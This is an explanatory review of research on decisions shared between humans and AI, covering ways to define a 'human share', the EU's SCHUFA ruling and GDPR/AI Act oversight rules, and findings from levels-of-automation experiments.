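# Experiments on decisions shared between humans and AI: varying how much each contributes

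## Why is comparing a human with an AI not enough?

People and computer systems now share many decisions in banks, hospitals, courts and workplaces. A doctor reads a scan after software has marked the suspicious areas, or a recruiter interviews the applicants whom a program ranked highest. A mixed decision is one to which at least one human and at least one machine contribute. The human share is how much the person contributes, and the machine share is how much the system contributes. Researchers have to state what these shares measure, since "80 percent human" can mean several things. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and computer scientists have run experiments on how people work with such systems and how those affected judge the results. Most of these experiments compare a human decision-maker with an AI, and far fewer vary how much each contributes.

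In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a consumer credit case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused the applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. When the applicant asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the weights it used as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual lending decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

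Suppose a bank's loan officers see an AI's score next to each application, and a researcher wants to know whether the AI's involvement changes how many loans default. In the simplest experiment, officers who see no score decide half of the applications, and the AI alone decides the other half. The researcher assigns applications to the two conditions at random, so that the groups are alike on average before anyone decides. If the officers and the AI approve the same number of loans, and 6 percent of the approved loans default in each condition, the researcher would report no difference between human and AI.

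The bank, however, uses neither arrangement. Its officers see the score, and their default rate could be 4 percent if they and the system catch each other's errors, or 8 percent if they defer to the score when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. The experiment's results are consistent with both rates. The researcher also wouldn't learn how often officers depart from the score, because no officer in the experiment sees one.

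### Human against AI

Studies that compare just two conditions, a human and an algorithm, are an established form of research. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people think algorithmic decisions are, and sorted the findings under four headings, one of which was human against algorithm. Researchers in this field often use vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that participants read and then judge. One group might read that a bank employee refused a loan, and another that an algorithm refused it, with every other word the same. This is a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions and the researcher compares that person's answers with each other. The second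 design needs fewer people, but it makes the contrast obvious to them, and an early answer can influence a later one.

Comparing a human with an AI can reveal large effects. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments on how humans interact with machines, describes a field experiment on sales calls for financial services. Chatbots sold about as much as experienced sales staff when customers did not know the caller was a chatbot. When customers learned this before the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. But the experiment does not show how customers would treat a human salesperson who reads out offers that a machine has picked.

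Findings like this one belong to the literature on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to hand decisions to an algorithm, even one that performs as well as a human or better. In other experiments, by contrast, some participants prefer automated advice to human advice (algorithm appreciation), and some fail to correct a system's mistakes (automation bias). Chugunova and Sele propose that these results conflict largely because the experiments differ in who had the authority to decide. They separate experiments in which the human keeps that authority and receives support, those in which human and machine produce a result jointly, and those in which the decision is left mainly or entirely to the machine. On their reading, people will rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too much, but resist giving up the decision altogether.

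If that is right, the same people could seem averse to a piece of software in one laboratory and appreciative of it in another, only because the laboratories gave it different amounts of authority. This remains a hypothesis because the pattern comes from comparing studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and measures. Testing it requires an experiment that varies only the division of authority.

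*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments that go partly beyond comparing a human with an algorithm. The 841 participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers in financial and romantic settings, and the experimenters varied how much control each decision-maker left to the participant and how good an outcome it offered. They found limited evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Control and benefits both mattered, and their relative weight depended on the setting. The paper also criticises earlier studies that told participants less about the algorithm than about the human, or gave no details about either, which makes any apparent aversion hard to interpret. However, these experiments varied only the control that participants kept. A loan applicant faces a different situation when an officer and a scoring system share the decision and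 the applicant has no part in it.

### What a single hybrid condition leaves open

Adding a third condition, usually called "hybrid" or "human plus AI", can still leave unclear how much the person contributes. Many such conditions describe a human in the loop, where a person takes part in an automated process and can change its result. This could mean a loan officer who studies every file and treats the AI's score as one fact among many, or one who clicks "confirm" two hundred times a day. A participant who reads that "a loan officer decided with the help of an AI" has to guess which is meant.

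In an experiment described in Chugunova and Sele's review, observers read about a physician's medical decisions. They rated correct decisions less positively, and incorrect ones less negatively, when the physician used an automated decision aid. Because the experiment tested only one level of machine involvement, we can't tell from it whether a slighter aid would have reduced credit and blame as much, or a more powerful one would have reduced them more.

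Some invented numbers make the problem exact. Suppose that participants rate the fairness of a loan decision from 1 to 7, and that the averages are 5.0 for the officer alone, 4.5 for the hybrid and 4.0 for the AI alone. The natural reading is that fairness declines steadily as the machine takes over. To check it, a researcher needs the response curve, which is the outcome plotted against the share, from fully human to fully automated. Many different curves pass through the same three points, even on the generous assumption that "hybrid" meant exactly half and half:

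| Machine share | Steady decline | Jump at first involvement | Early peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the "jump" column, fairness drops as soon as any machine takes part, stays level, and drops again when the last human leaves. In the "early peak" column, people welcome a little machine help but dislike a lot of it. A bank that plans to leave 80 percent of the decision with its officers would gain 0.4 points under the "early peak" pattern and lose 0.5 under the "jump" pattern. A three-condition study would have produced identical data in both cases.

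Other results would narrow the possibilities slightly. If the hybrid average were higher than the averages at both ends, the researcher could rule out a steady trend and conclude that the curve has a peak, but could not locate it. If the hybrid scored the same as the AI alone, the explanation could be a jump as soon as the AI is involved, a threshold anywhere below the hybrid's AI share, or a gradual fall that levels off early.

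The hybrid condition is also vague, which can make its average misleading. Participants might ignore degrees of involvement entirely, giving 5.0 when they believe the human decided and 4.0 when they believe the machine did. If half of them picture the careful officer and half picture the one who clicks "confirm", the hybrid average is again 4.5. This would suggest a moderate view of shared decisions that no participant holds. The problem might be visible in the spread of the individual ratings, but not in the averages.

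Researchers often test only the extremes despite these weaknesses, and much of the reason is statistical. To compare results across different rating scales, they convert them into a standardised effect size such as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, slightly adjusted for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example is 1.5 points, the one-point gap between officer and AI gives a g of about 0.67. A confidence interval is a range that shows the uncertainty around such an estimate. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. With 100 people in each group, the interval around the one-point gap would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 points.

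Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a study needs fewer than 40 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the one-point gap between a fully human decision and full automation. It needs almost 900 per group to detect the 0.2-point gap between a fully human decision and one with a 20 percent machine share on the steady curve. Comparing the two ends therefore takes far fewer people, provided that the largest difference lies between them. On the early-peak curve, the largest difference is the 1.4-point gap between a 20 percent machine share and full automation.

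### The legal weight of the division

In the European Union, how a decision is divided between a human and an AI can also determine which rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, there must be safeguards, including the right to human intervention. The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule easily by placing an officer between the score and the customer and calling the decision human.

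The CJEU closed much of that route in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, that this calculation is automated, and that the score significantly affects the applicant because lenders draw strongly on it. It therefore held that producing a score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The judges worried that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection. The agency could describe its score as mere preparation, while the lender, which made the formal decision, could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

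The outcome depended on evidence about behaviour. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the score counts as a decision because of the factual finding that applicants with poor scores are refused almost automatically. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Agreement between officer and score is also not enough to show reliance, because an officer who refuses 95 percent of applicants with poor scores may be deferring to the score or may be reaching the same conclusion from the file. An experiment can separate the two by comparing officers who see the score with officers who do not. A study that compares unaided officers with the system alone has no officers who see the score.

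Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. The member states seem to have resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. For now, the existing wording and the Court's interpretation of it apply.

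According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The article does not specify how much the human must contribute to a decision. An officer who can override the system but never does might pass a formal check while contributing almost nothing to the outcome. Whether that counts as effective oversight is partly an empirical question.

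Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for assessing loan applications, a high-risk use, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

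## What can "80 percent human" mean?

EU law sets no figure for the human share, but an experiment that varies it needs one. The assigned share is the division the researcher sets or announces. It may differ from the exercised share, which is the influence each party actually had on the outcome. An assigned share can take at least six forms: a weight in an average, votes on a panel, a fraction of the cases, stages of the work, a limit on how far the human may override the machine, or the probability that each party's choice takes effect.

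An invented bank can illustrate all six. A loan officer working alone decides 80 percent of applications correctly, which means approving applicants who would repay and refusing those who would default. The AI alone decides 90 percent correctly. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong about an application whether or not the officer is. The officer and the AI each score an application from 0 to 100, and the bank approves it at 50 or above. In every version below, the bank could describe its decisions as 80 percent human.

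### Weights and votes

The most literal reading of a share is a weight in an average. If *w* is the human share, then:

final score = *w* × human score + (1 − *w*) × AI score

Suppose the officer gives an applicant 60 and the AI gives 40. With *w* at 0.8, the final score is 48 + 8 = 56, and the bank approves the loan. If the officer gives another applicant 52 and the AI again gives 40, the final score is 49.6, and the bank refuses. The AI's score changed the outcome only for the second applicant, whom the officer had placed near the cutoff. If the officer gives 62.5 or more, the bank approves the loan even when the AI gives 0. If the officer gives less than 37.5, the bank refuses even when the AI gives 100. If most of the officer's scores fall outside that range, giving the AI a 20 percent share leaves most decisions unchanged.

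Each party's influence on the final score also depends on how widely its scores vary. If the officer's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the AI's have a standard deviation of 20, weights of 80 and 20 percent reduce both to 4 points. The AI then accounts for half of the variation in the final scores despite its 20 percent weight, provided the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. A researcher can prevent this by rescaling both sets to the same standard deviation before averaging.

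*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same formula for organisations that weigh an AI's recommendation against a separately validated procedure. The AI's weight runs from 0, where the organisation follows the validated procedure alone, to 1, where it delegates fully to the AI. The weight can change from one decision to the next, so an organisation could give the AI an average weight of 20 percent over a year without using that weight in any particular case.

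Averaging requires scores, so when each party can only answer yes or no, the natural equivalent is a majority vote. But if one officer holds 80 percent of the votes and the AI holds 20 percent, the officer wins every disagreement and the AI never affects the outcome. For the AI's vote to matter, an 80/20 panel needs more members, such as four officers and one AI with one vote each.

On that panel the AI is decisive only when the officers split two against two, which has a probability of 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 15.4 percent. Each officer is decisive slightly less often, in 12.5 percent of cases, because the more accurate AI makes the other four votes less likely to split evenly. The panel reaches the right decision when at least three officers are right (81.9 percent of cases), or when two are right and so is the AI (another 13.8 percent), for a total of 95.7 percent. Five officers without an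 AI would be right in 94.2 percent of cases. Most of the improvement on a single officer's 80 percent therefore comes from having five voters, and replacing the fifth officer with the AI adds only 1.5 points.

These figures assume that the panel members judge independently. *First Steps Towards Human AI Ranking Aggregation* analyses panels whose members revise their judgments under an AI's influence, and formally describes when this harms the group by making its members depend on one another. In the extreme case, all four officers see the AI's answer and adopt it. The panel still has four human votes out of five, but it is right exactly as often as the AI, 90 percent of the time.

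The number of votes can also vary with the case. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a human and an AI judge each case independently, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. The bank's officer and AI would disagree in 26 percent of all cases, with only the officer right in 8 percent and only the AI right in 18 percent. If a second, equally accurate officer broke the ties, the procedure would be right in 92.8 percent of cases. Humans cast half the votes when the first two judges agree and two thirds when they disagree, so the human share of the votes is not fixed.

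### Cases and stages

A bank can also split the applications between humans and the AI, which is called routing. The human share is then the fraction of applications that humans decide. If humans are right 80 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, and the bank sends a random 20 percent of applications to the AI, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82 percent.

Few banks would assign applications at random, since many AI systems give a confidence level for each prediction. Suppose the AI decides the 20 percent of applications where its confidence is highest, and gets 99 percent of them right. If the officers still get 80 percent of the rest right, overall accuracy rises to 83.8 percent.

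However, the applications that are easy for the AI may also be easy for people. If the officers would be right on 95 percent of the AI's confident cases, their overall average of 80 percent means they would be right on only about 76 percent of the others. Overall accuracy would then be 80.8 percent, lower than with random routing. The gain from routing equals the machine share multiplied by the AI's advantage *on the cases it receives*, which is 4 points on the confident cases and 10 points on a random selection. If a study reports only that 20 percent of cases went to the AI, readers can't calculate the gain because they don't know the AI's advantage on those cases.

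The bank can also divide the work on each case instead of dividing the cases. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes ensembling, in which a human and an AI solve the same problem and their answers are combined, from arrangements in which each does a different part of the task. In its hiring example, an AI joins two recruiters. In one version, all three judge whether to hire the candidate, and their predictions are combined. In the other, the AI checks whether the candidate reaches a threshold on measurable skills, and the recruiters make the final choice. The AI is one of three participants in both versions, so a head count puts the machine share at one third. But the recruiters can outvote the AI in the first version, while in the second they may never see a candidate who fails its skills check.

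No standard formula turns stages into a percentage. One could count them, so that if the bank's process has five steps and the AI performs one, the process is 80 percent human. That figure is the same whether the AI collects documents, which may leave every outcome to the officers, or screens out 60 of every 100 applicants as too risky, which settles most outcomes before an officer makes any choice.

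The human share can also be measured by time. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a continuous quantity and estimate how much human work time an AI displaces at each level of accuracy. They reason that a more accurate model saves time because it leaves the worker less uncertainty to resolve. Measuring time helps a firm work out its wage bill, but it is a poor guide to who determines the outcome. If the screening step would take an officer 5 minutes out of 100, the bank's process is 95 percent human by time, even though the AI refuses most applicants.

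A machine can also have different amounts of authority within one process. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes a system that operates at level 10 of a ten-level automation scale when it carries out an action the user has chosen, and then at level 4 when it suggests an insight. The average, level 7, would not describe either step.

### Limits and lotteries

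An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's recommendation. An experimenter can limit the size or number of overrides, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested both limits. In an experiment with 288 people, participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could choose to have their bonus based on the forecasts of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose the model. The figure was 76 percent in the group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent in the group that could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

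The two limits are hard to convert into one another because ten percentiles is a tenth of the scale, while ten forecasts is half of the cases. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far participants could move the model's forecasts. With limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose the model, compared with 47 percent of those who could not change its forecasts. Participants who chose the model did not use all the change they were allowed. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.33. An assigned limit therefore sets the maximum influence a person can have, and their actual influence may be smaller.

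If the officer can change the AI's score by at most *d* points, the final score is the officer's score when it is within that limit, and otherwise the closest score that is. For the applicant with a human score of 60 and an AI score of 40, a limit of 5 points gives 45 and a refusal, while a limit of 10 gives 50 and an approval. A limit of 80 points on a 100-point scale might be called "80 percent human", but it would almost never restrict the officer, and this applicant's final score would be 60.

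A limit on the number of overrides has a similar problem. The bank's officer and AI disagree in 26 percent of cases, so an allowance of 80 overrides per 100 applications lets the officer override the AI in every disagreement. If the officer always does so, accuracy is 80 percent, the same as without the AI. Even an allowance of 20 overrides, nominally 20 percent human, would cover about three quarters of the disagreements.

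The limit can also apply to the options people can choose from. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by choosing which burning tile to put out. An AI gave every tile a value, rescaled so that the best scored 1 and the worst 0. Players could choose only tiles whose values, after a small random boost, were within *ε* of the best. At *ε* = 1 they could choose any burning tile, and close to 0 they could usually choose only the one the AI rated highest. They did best at about 0.1, where their average result was better than both the unaided players' and the AI's.

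The parameter *ε* ranges from 0 to 1, but the fraction of options it leaves the player also depends on how the AI values them. Leaving aside the random boost, suppose the AI values four tiles at 1, 0.95, 0.4 and 0. An *ε* of 0.1 then leaves two of them. If the values are 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the same *ε* leaves only one, so the player has no choice.

Counting options avoids that difficulty, but equal steps in the count may not have equal effects. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an AI left participants one, two, four or six actions to choose from, and most of the measurable change came between having no choice and having some. Participants with only one action decided faster and more accurately than everyone else, but felt less autonomous. Speed and accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups, although accuracy seemed to decline somewhat as the number of actions rose.

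Finally, a share can be a probability. Under random implementation, the human and the machine both decide every case, and a lottery with known odds picks whose choice takes effect. At 80 percent human, the officer's choice takes effect with a probability of 0.8. Expected accuracy is 82 percent, as with random routing, but the officer has to study every application.

The lottery uses the same 0.8 and 0.2 as the average but produces different results. The applicants the officer scored at 60 and 52 each have an 80 percent chance of approval, because the officer would approve both and the AI would refuse both. Averaging always approves the first and refuses the second. *An Entropy-Based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory* draws a related distinction between models that blend human and AI preferences and its own approach, in which a delegation rule selects one party's action at each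 step.

### Why results under different meanings don't compare

The bank's results at "80 percent human" look like this:

| Meaning of the share | What 80 percent fixes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in an average | Officer's score counts four times as much as the AI's | Depends on the spread of scores |
| Votes on a panel | Four officers and one AI | 95.7% |
| Cases, routed at random | Officers decide 80 in 100 | 82% |
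| Cases, AI takes its most confident | Officers decide 80 in 100 | 83.8% if officers stay at 80% |
| Stages | Officers perform four steps of five | Depends on the step |
| Limit on overrides | Officer may overrule 80 in 100 | 80% if the officer always insists |
| Probability of taking effect | Officer's choice counts with probability 0.8 | 82% |

The officers and the AI are equally good in every row. The definition of the share is enough to produce the gap between 95.7 percent and 80 percent, but a reader who saw those figures in two different studies might attribute it to the tasks or the participants.

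The response curves also differ in shape. Under random routing, accuracy rises in a straight line from 80 percent with no machine to 90 percent with no human. On the five-member panel, accuracy is 94.2 percent with five officers and peaks at 95.7 percent with four officers and one AI. Replacing more officers with copies of the same AI, which always vote alike, lowers accuracy to 94.4 percent with three officers. With two or fewer it is 90 percent, because three identical votes are already a majority. If both sets of results were plotted against "human share", the same machine involvement would sometimes help and sometimes hurt, so results that use different meanings of the share can't go on one axis.

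A classification by Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, helps to explain why. They distinguish three structures:

- In full delegation, the AI decides without a human.
- In sequential decision-making, one party's output becomes the other's input, in either order. An AI might shortlist applicants for a human, or a human might select candidates for an AI to assess.
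- In aggregated decision-making, humans and AI each reach a judgment, and a rule such as averaging or voting combines them.

Weights and votes are forms of aggregation. Stages and limits on override are forms of sequential decision-making, and when override is limited, the AI goes before the human. Routing delegates some cases fully to the AI and leaves the others to people. Random implementation falls between these structures because both parties judge every case, as in aggregation, but only one judgment has any effect. Changing a share in an aggregated structure changes the combining rule, whereas changing it in a sequential structure may change the information or options one party has, which can alter that party's judgment too.

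Surveys can blur these differences without anyone noticing. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), which surveyed managers about recruitment and performance evaluation, defines AI weight as the weight people assign to the AI in a joint decision. It cites earlier findings that managers would give an AI roughly 25 to 30 percent. A manager who answers "30 percent" could mean that the AI's judgment should make up 30 percent of an average, or that the AI should decide three files in every ten.

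A questionnaire item in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for assessing firms' opportunities and risks from AI, combines several meanings in one scale. One answer is that AI recommends 10 to 30 percent of decisions and a human must approve them. The next is that 30 to 55 percent are automated with human override, and the top answer is that more than 55 percent are fully automated. If an AI recommends 80 percent of a firm's decisions and a manager approves each one, the firm fits the top answer by percentage but the 10 to 30 percent answer by description.

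### The case against any single percentage

Some researchers would object to the percentage even if every study defined it carefully. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reduces many dimensions to one. It doesn't specify whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the human has formed a view, or whether it acts unless stopped or waits for an instruction. They think this vagueness lets companies present a system as safe without showing that the human has any effect. A label such as "80 percent human" could serve the same purpose while looking more scientific.

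An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025), lists what such a description omits. Drawing mainly on clinical decision-making, it identifies eight dimensions on which combinations of humans and machines differ, including which agents take part, who controls whom, the order in which they contribute, and how far their information overlaps. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) identifies a different set of eight dimensions for tasks that a person and an AI share. Authority over the decision is only one of them, and the paper divides it into 20 levels.

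The order in which the human and the AI contribute can change how much each influences the decision, even when their assigned weights stay the same. Suppose two banks both give the officer's score a weight of 80 percent, and the AI scores an applicant 40. At the first bank, the officer gives a score of 60 before seeing the AI's. The final score is 56, and the applicant is approved. At the second, the officer would also have given 60, but sees the AI's score first and settles on 50, halfway between the two. The final score is 48, and the applicant is refused. The AI has influenced this result both directly and through the officer, so its effective weight is 60 percent, although both banks could truthfully report an 80/20 split.

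One way to get a single number is to measure several dimensions and combine them. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) does this with three quantities, each between 0 and 1: how much authority the system has, how little power humans have to override it, and how slowly anyone would detect a failure. The paper uses the largest of the three as the overall level of automation, on the grounds that one weak safeguard can be enough for harm to go unchecked. It mentions the mean and the product as alternatives.

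How automated a system appears depends heavily on how its values are combined. An invented system might have a value of 0.5 because a human approves each decision, 0.1 because overriding is easy, and 0.9 because failures come to light slowly. The maximum makes it 90 percent automated, the mean 50 percent and the product 4.5 percent. Using the maximum makes sense for assessing risk, but it would be a strange measure of how much the human contributed to a loan decision, since slow detection of failures need not change who made it.

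A simpler scale can still help researchers compare very different tasks. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers grant to AI, places every task on one five-level scale, ordered by who decides and who acts. The researchers can then ask, for example, whether developers give AI less autonomy on tasks for which they feel more accountable. The levels show whether AI has more autonomy on one task than on another, but they can't be converted to percentages, because the step from level 1 to level 2 may not be as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

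The objection is valid if "80 percent human" is meant as a complete description of a decision. It is weaker against an experiment that varies the share in one stated sense and keeps other dimensions constant, such as who goes first and what each party sees. The resulting curve applies only to that sense of the share under those conditions. A bank that plans to send a fifth of its applications to an AI cannot infer the likely effect from an experiment on weighted averages, even one that gave the machine's judgment a 20 percent weight.

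## What did earlier research on levels of automation find?

Engineers were already grading the division of work between people and computers in the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limit of the depths at which they could safely work, and fully autonomous robots did not yet exist, so the practical options were arrangements in which an operator and a computer each did part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank put these arrangements on a ten-level scale that researchers still use. The table paraphrases a later wording of the scale from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*.

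| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists every option |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the human |
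| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

A bank's loan system is at level 5 if an officer has to click "confirm" before each refusal goes out, and at level 6 if refusals go out automatically unless the officer stops them within an hour.

Most of this scale concerns the choice of an action. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the idea to four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At a bank, a computer could collect a loan applicant's records, estimate the risk of default, recommend a refusal and send the letter. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so the bank might fully automate the risk estimate but leave the choice to a loan officer.

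### Ten levels in one experiment

Endsley and Kaber had already tested their own ten-level scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split a control task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The levels differed in whether the human, the computer or both performed each function. Thirty people worked through simulated trials in which the automation failed several times. The researchers measured performance, workload and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next).

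People benefited most when the computer implemented the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, recovery was worse if the operator had played no part in implementation. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

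In that last result, the poorest outcome occurred in the middle of the range, so comparing only the human alone with the machine alone would not reveal it. The experiment had only 30 participants, so it is better evidence that such a dip can occur than of how deep it usually is.

### Better routine work, worse failures

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues statistically combined the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage, or if it also took over later stages. Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each study, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order), and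 averaged it across studies.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Human-factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result is the least certain, since two studies found strong increases with more automation and six found strong decreases. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on driving as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

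The loss seemed to appear mainly between the second and third stages, where the computer goes from analysing information to choosing or recommending an action. In the six studies that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation correlated +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, as they must if they are to take over. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The boundary is a good hypothesis to test, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a correlation of −0.90 implies.

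"Breakdown" here also meant only that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A credit-scoring system is more likely to keep running and give a wrong score. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so these failures are included in the weaker −0.29 result.

A study in which the automation never fails would not measure the loss. Suppose a bank tests two systems, one that recommends a decision and one that only summarises the file. When the systems work, officers are right in 95 percent of cases with the recommendation and 90 percent with the summary. When the systems fail, officers are right in 40 percent of cases with the recommendation and 70 percent with the summary. A study without failures would show only the recommendation's five-point advantage.

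Including failures at a realistic rate may not be enough either. If they affect one case in 50, overall accuracy is 93.9 percent with the recommendation and 89.6 percent with the summary, so the average still hides the problem. Yet the bank would lose less with the summary if a mistake during a failure costs more than about eight times as much as an ordinary one. Researchers need to create enough failures to measure performance during them, and to report that performance separately.

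### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies had tested anyone other than students. Those four tested military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one study, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran a simulator experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, whose situation awareness improved with more automation.

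A nuclear-plant study published in 2019 concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), objected that the study hadn't properly tested the model, because the system that guided operators through procedures kept working throughout. Only the plant's pressure relief equipment failed. Automation that helps operators manage a fault could well improve their performance if the automation itself doesn't fail. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and it assessed situation awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. Operators' own ratings did show the expected trend.

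Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). The objection about what failed seems decisive against that one study, because a test of automation failure needs the automation to fail. But evidence from professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. For now, the trade-off has reasonable support in laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

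### The case against a single ladder

The other criticism is that the scale combines features that a bank could change separately. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 in whose consent it needs, and levels 7 to 9 in what it tells the human afterwards. A single scale also leaves out many possible arrangements. In Endsley and Kaber's scheme, the human, the computer or both can perform each of four functions, which allows 81 combinations, but their scale has ten levels.

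Practitioners have had the same difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written a simple hierarchy of levels into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. After some experience, several airlines decided that the linear hierarchy "does not exist" and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

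The level of automation also predicts people's behaviour poorly. The survey that supplied the table above found that studies of AI advice at level 4 had conflicting results on whether experts over-trust the system.

Researchers who still use levels accept some of these criticisms. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, David Kaber accepted that experiments had produced conflicting results, but defended the levels as useful to designers and argued against discarding them without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to Kaber's doubts by arguing that simplifying the trade-off model or elaborating it could make it more useful in design. The meta-analysis also avoided the worst comparisons by ranking one system above another only when the first was at least as automated in every respect. None of its 18 studies compared a high level at an early stage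 with a low level at a later one.

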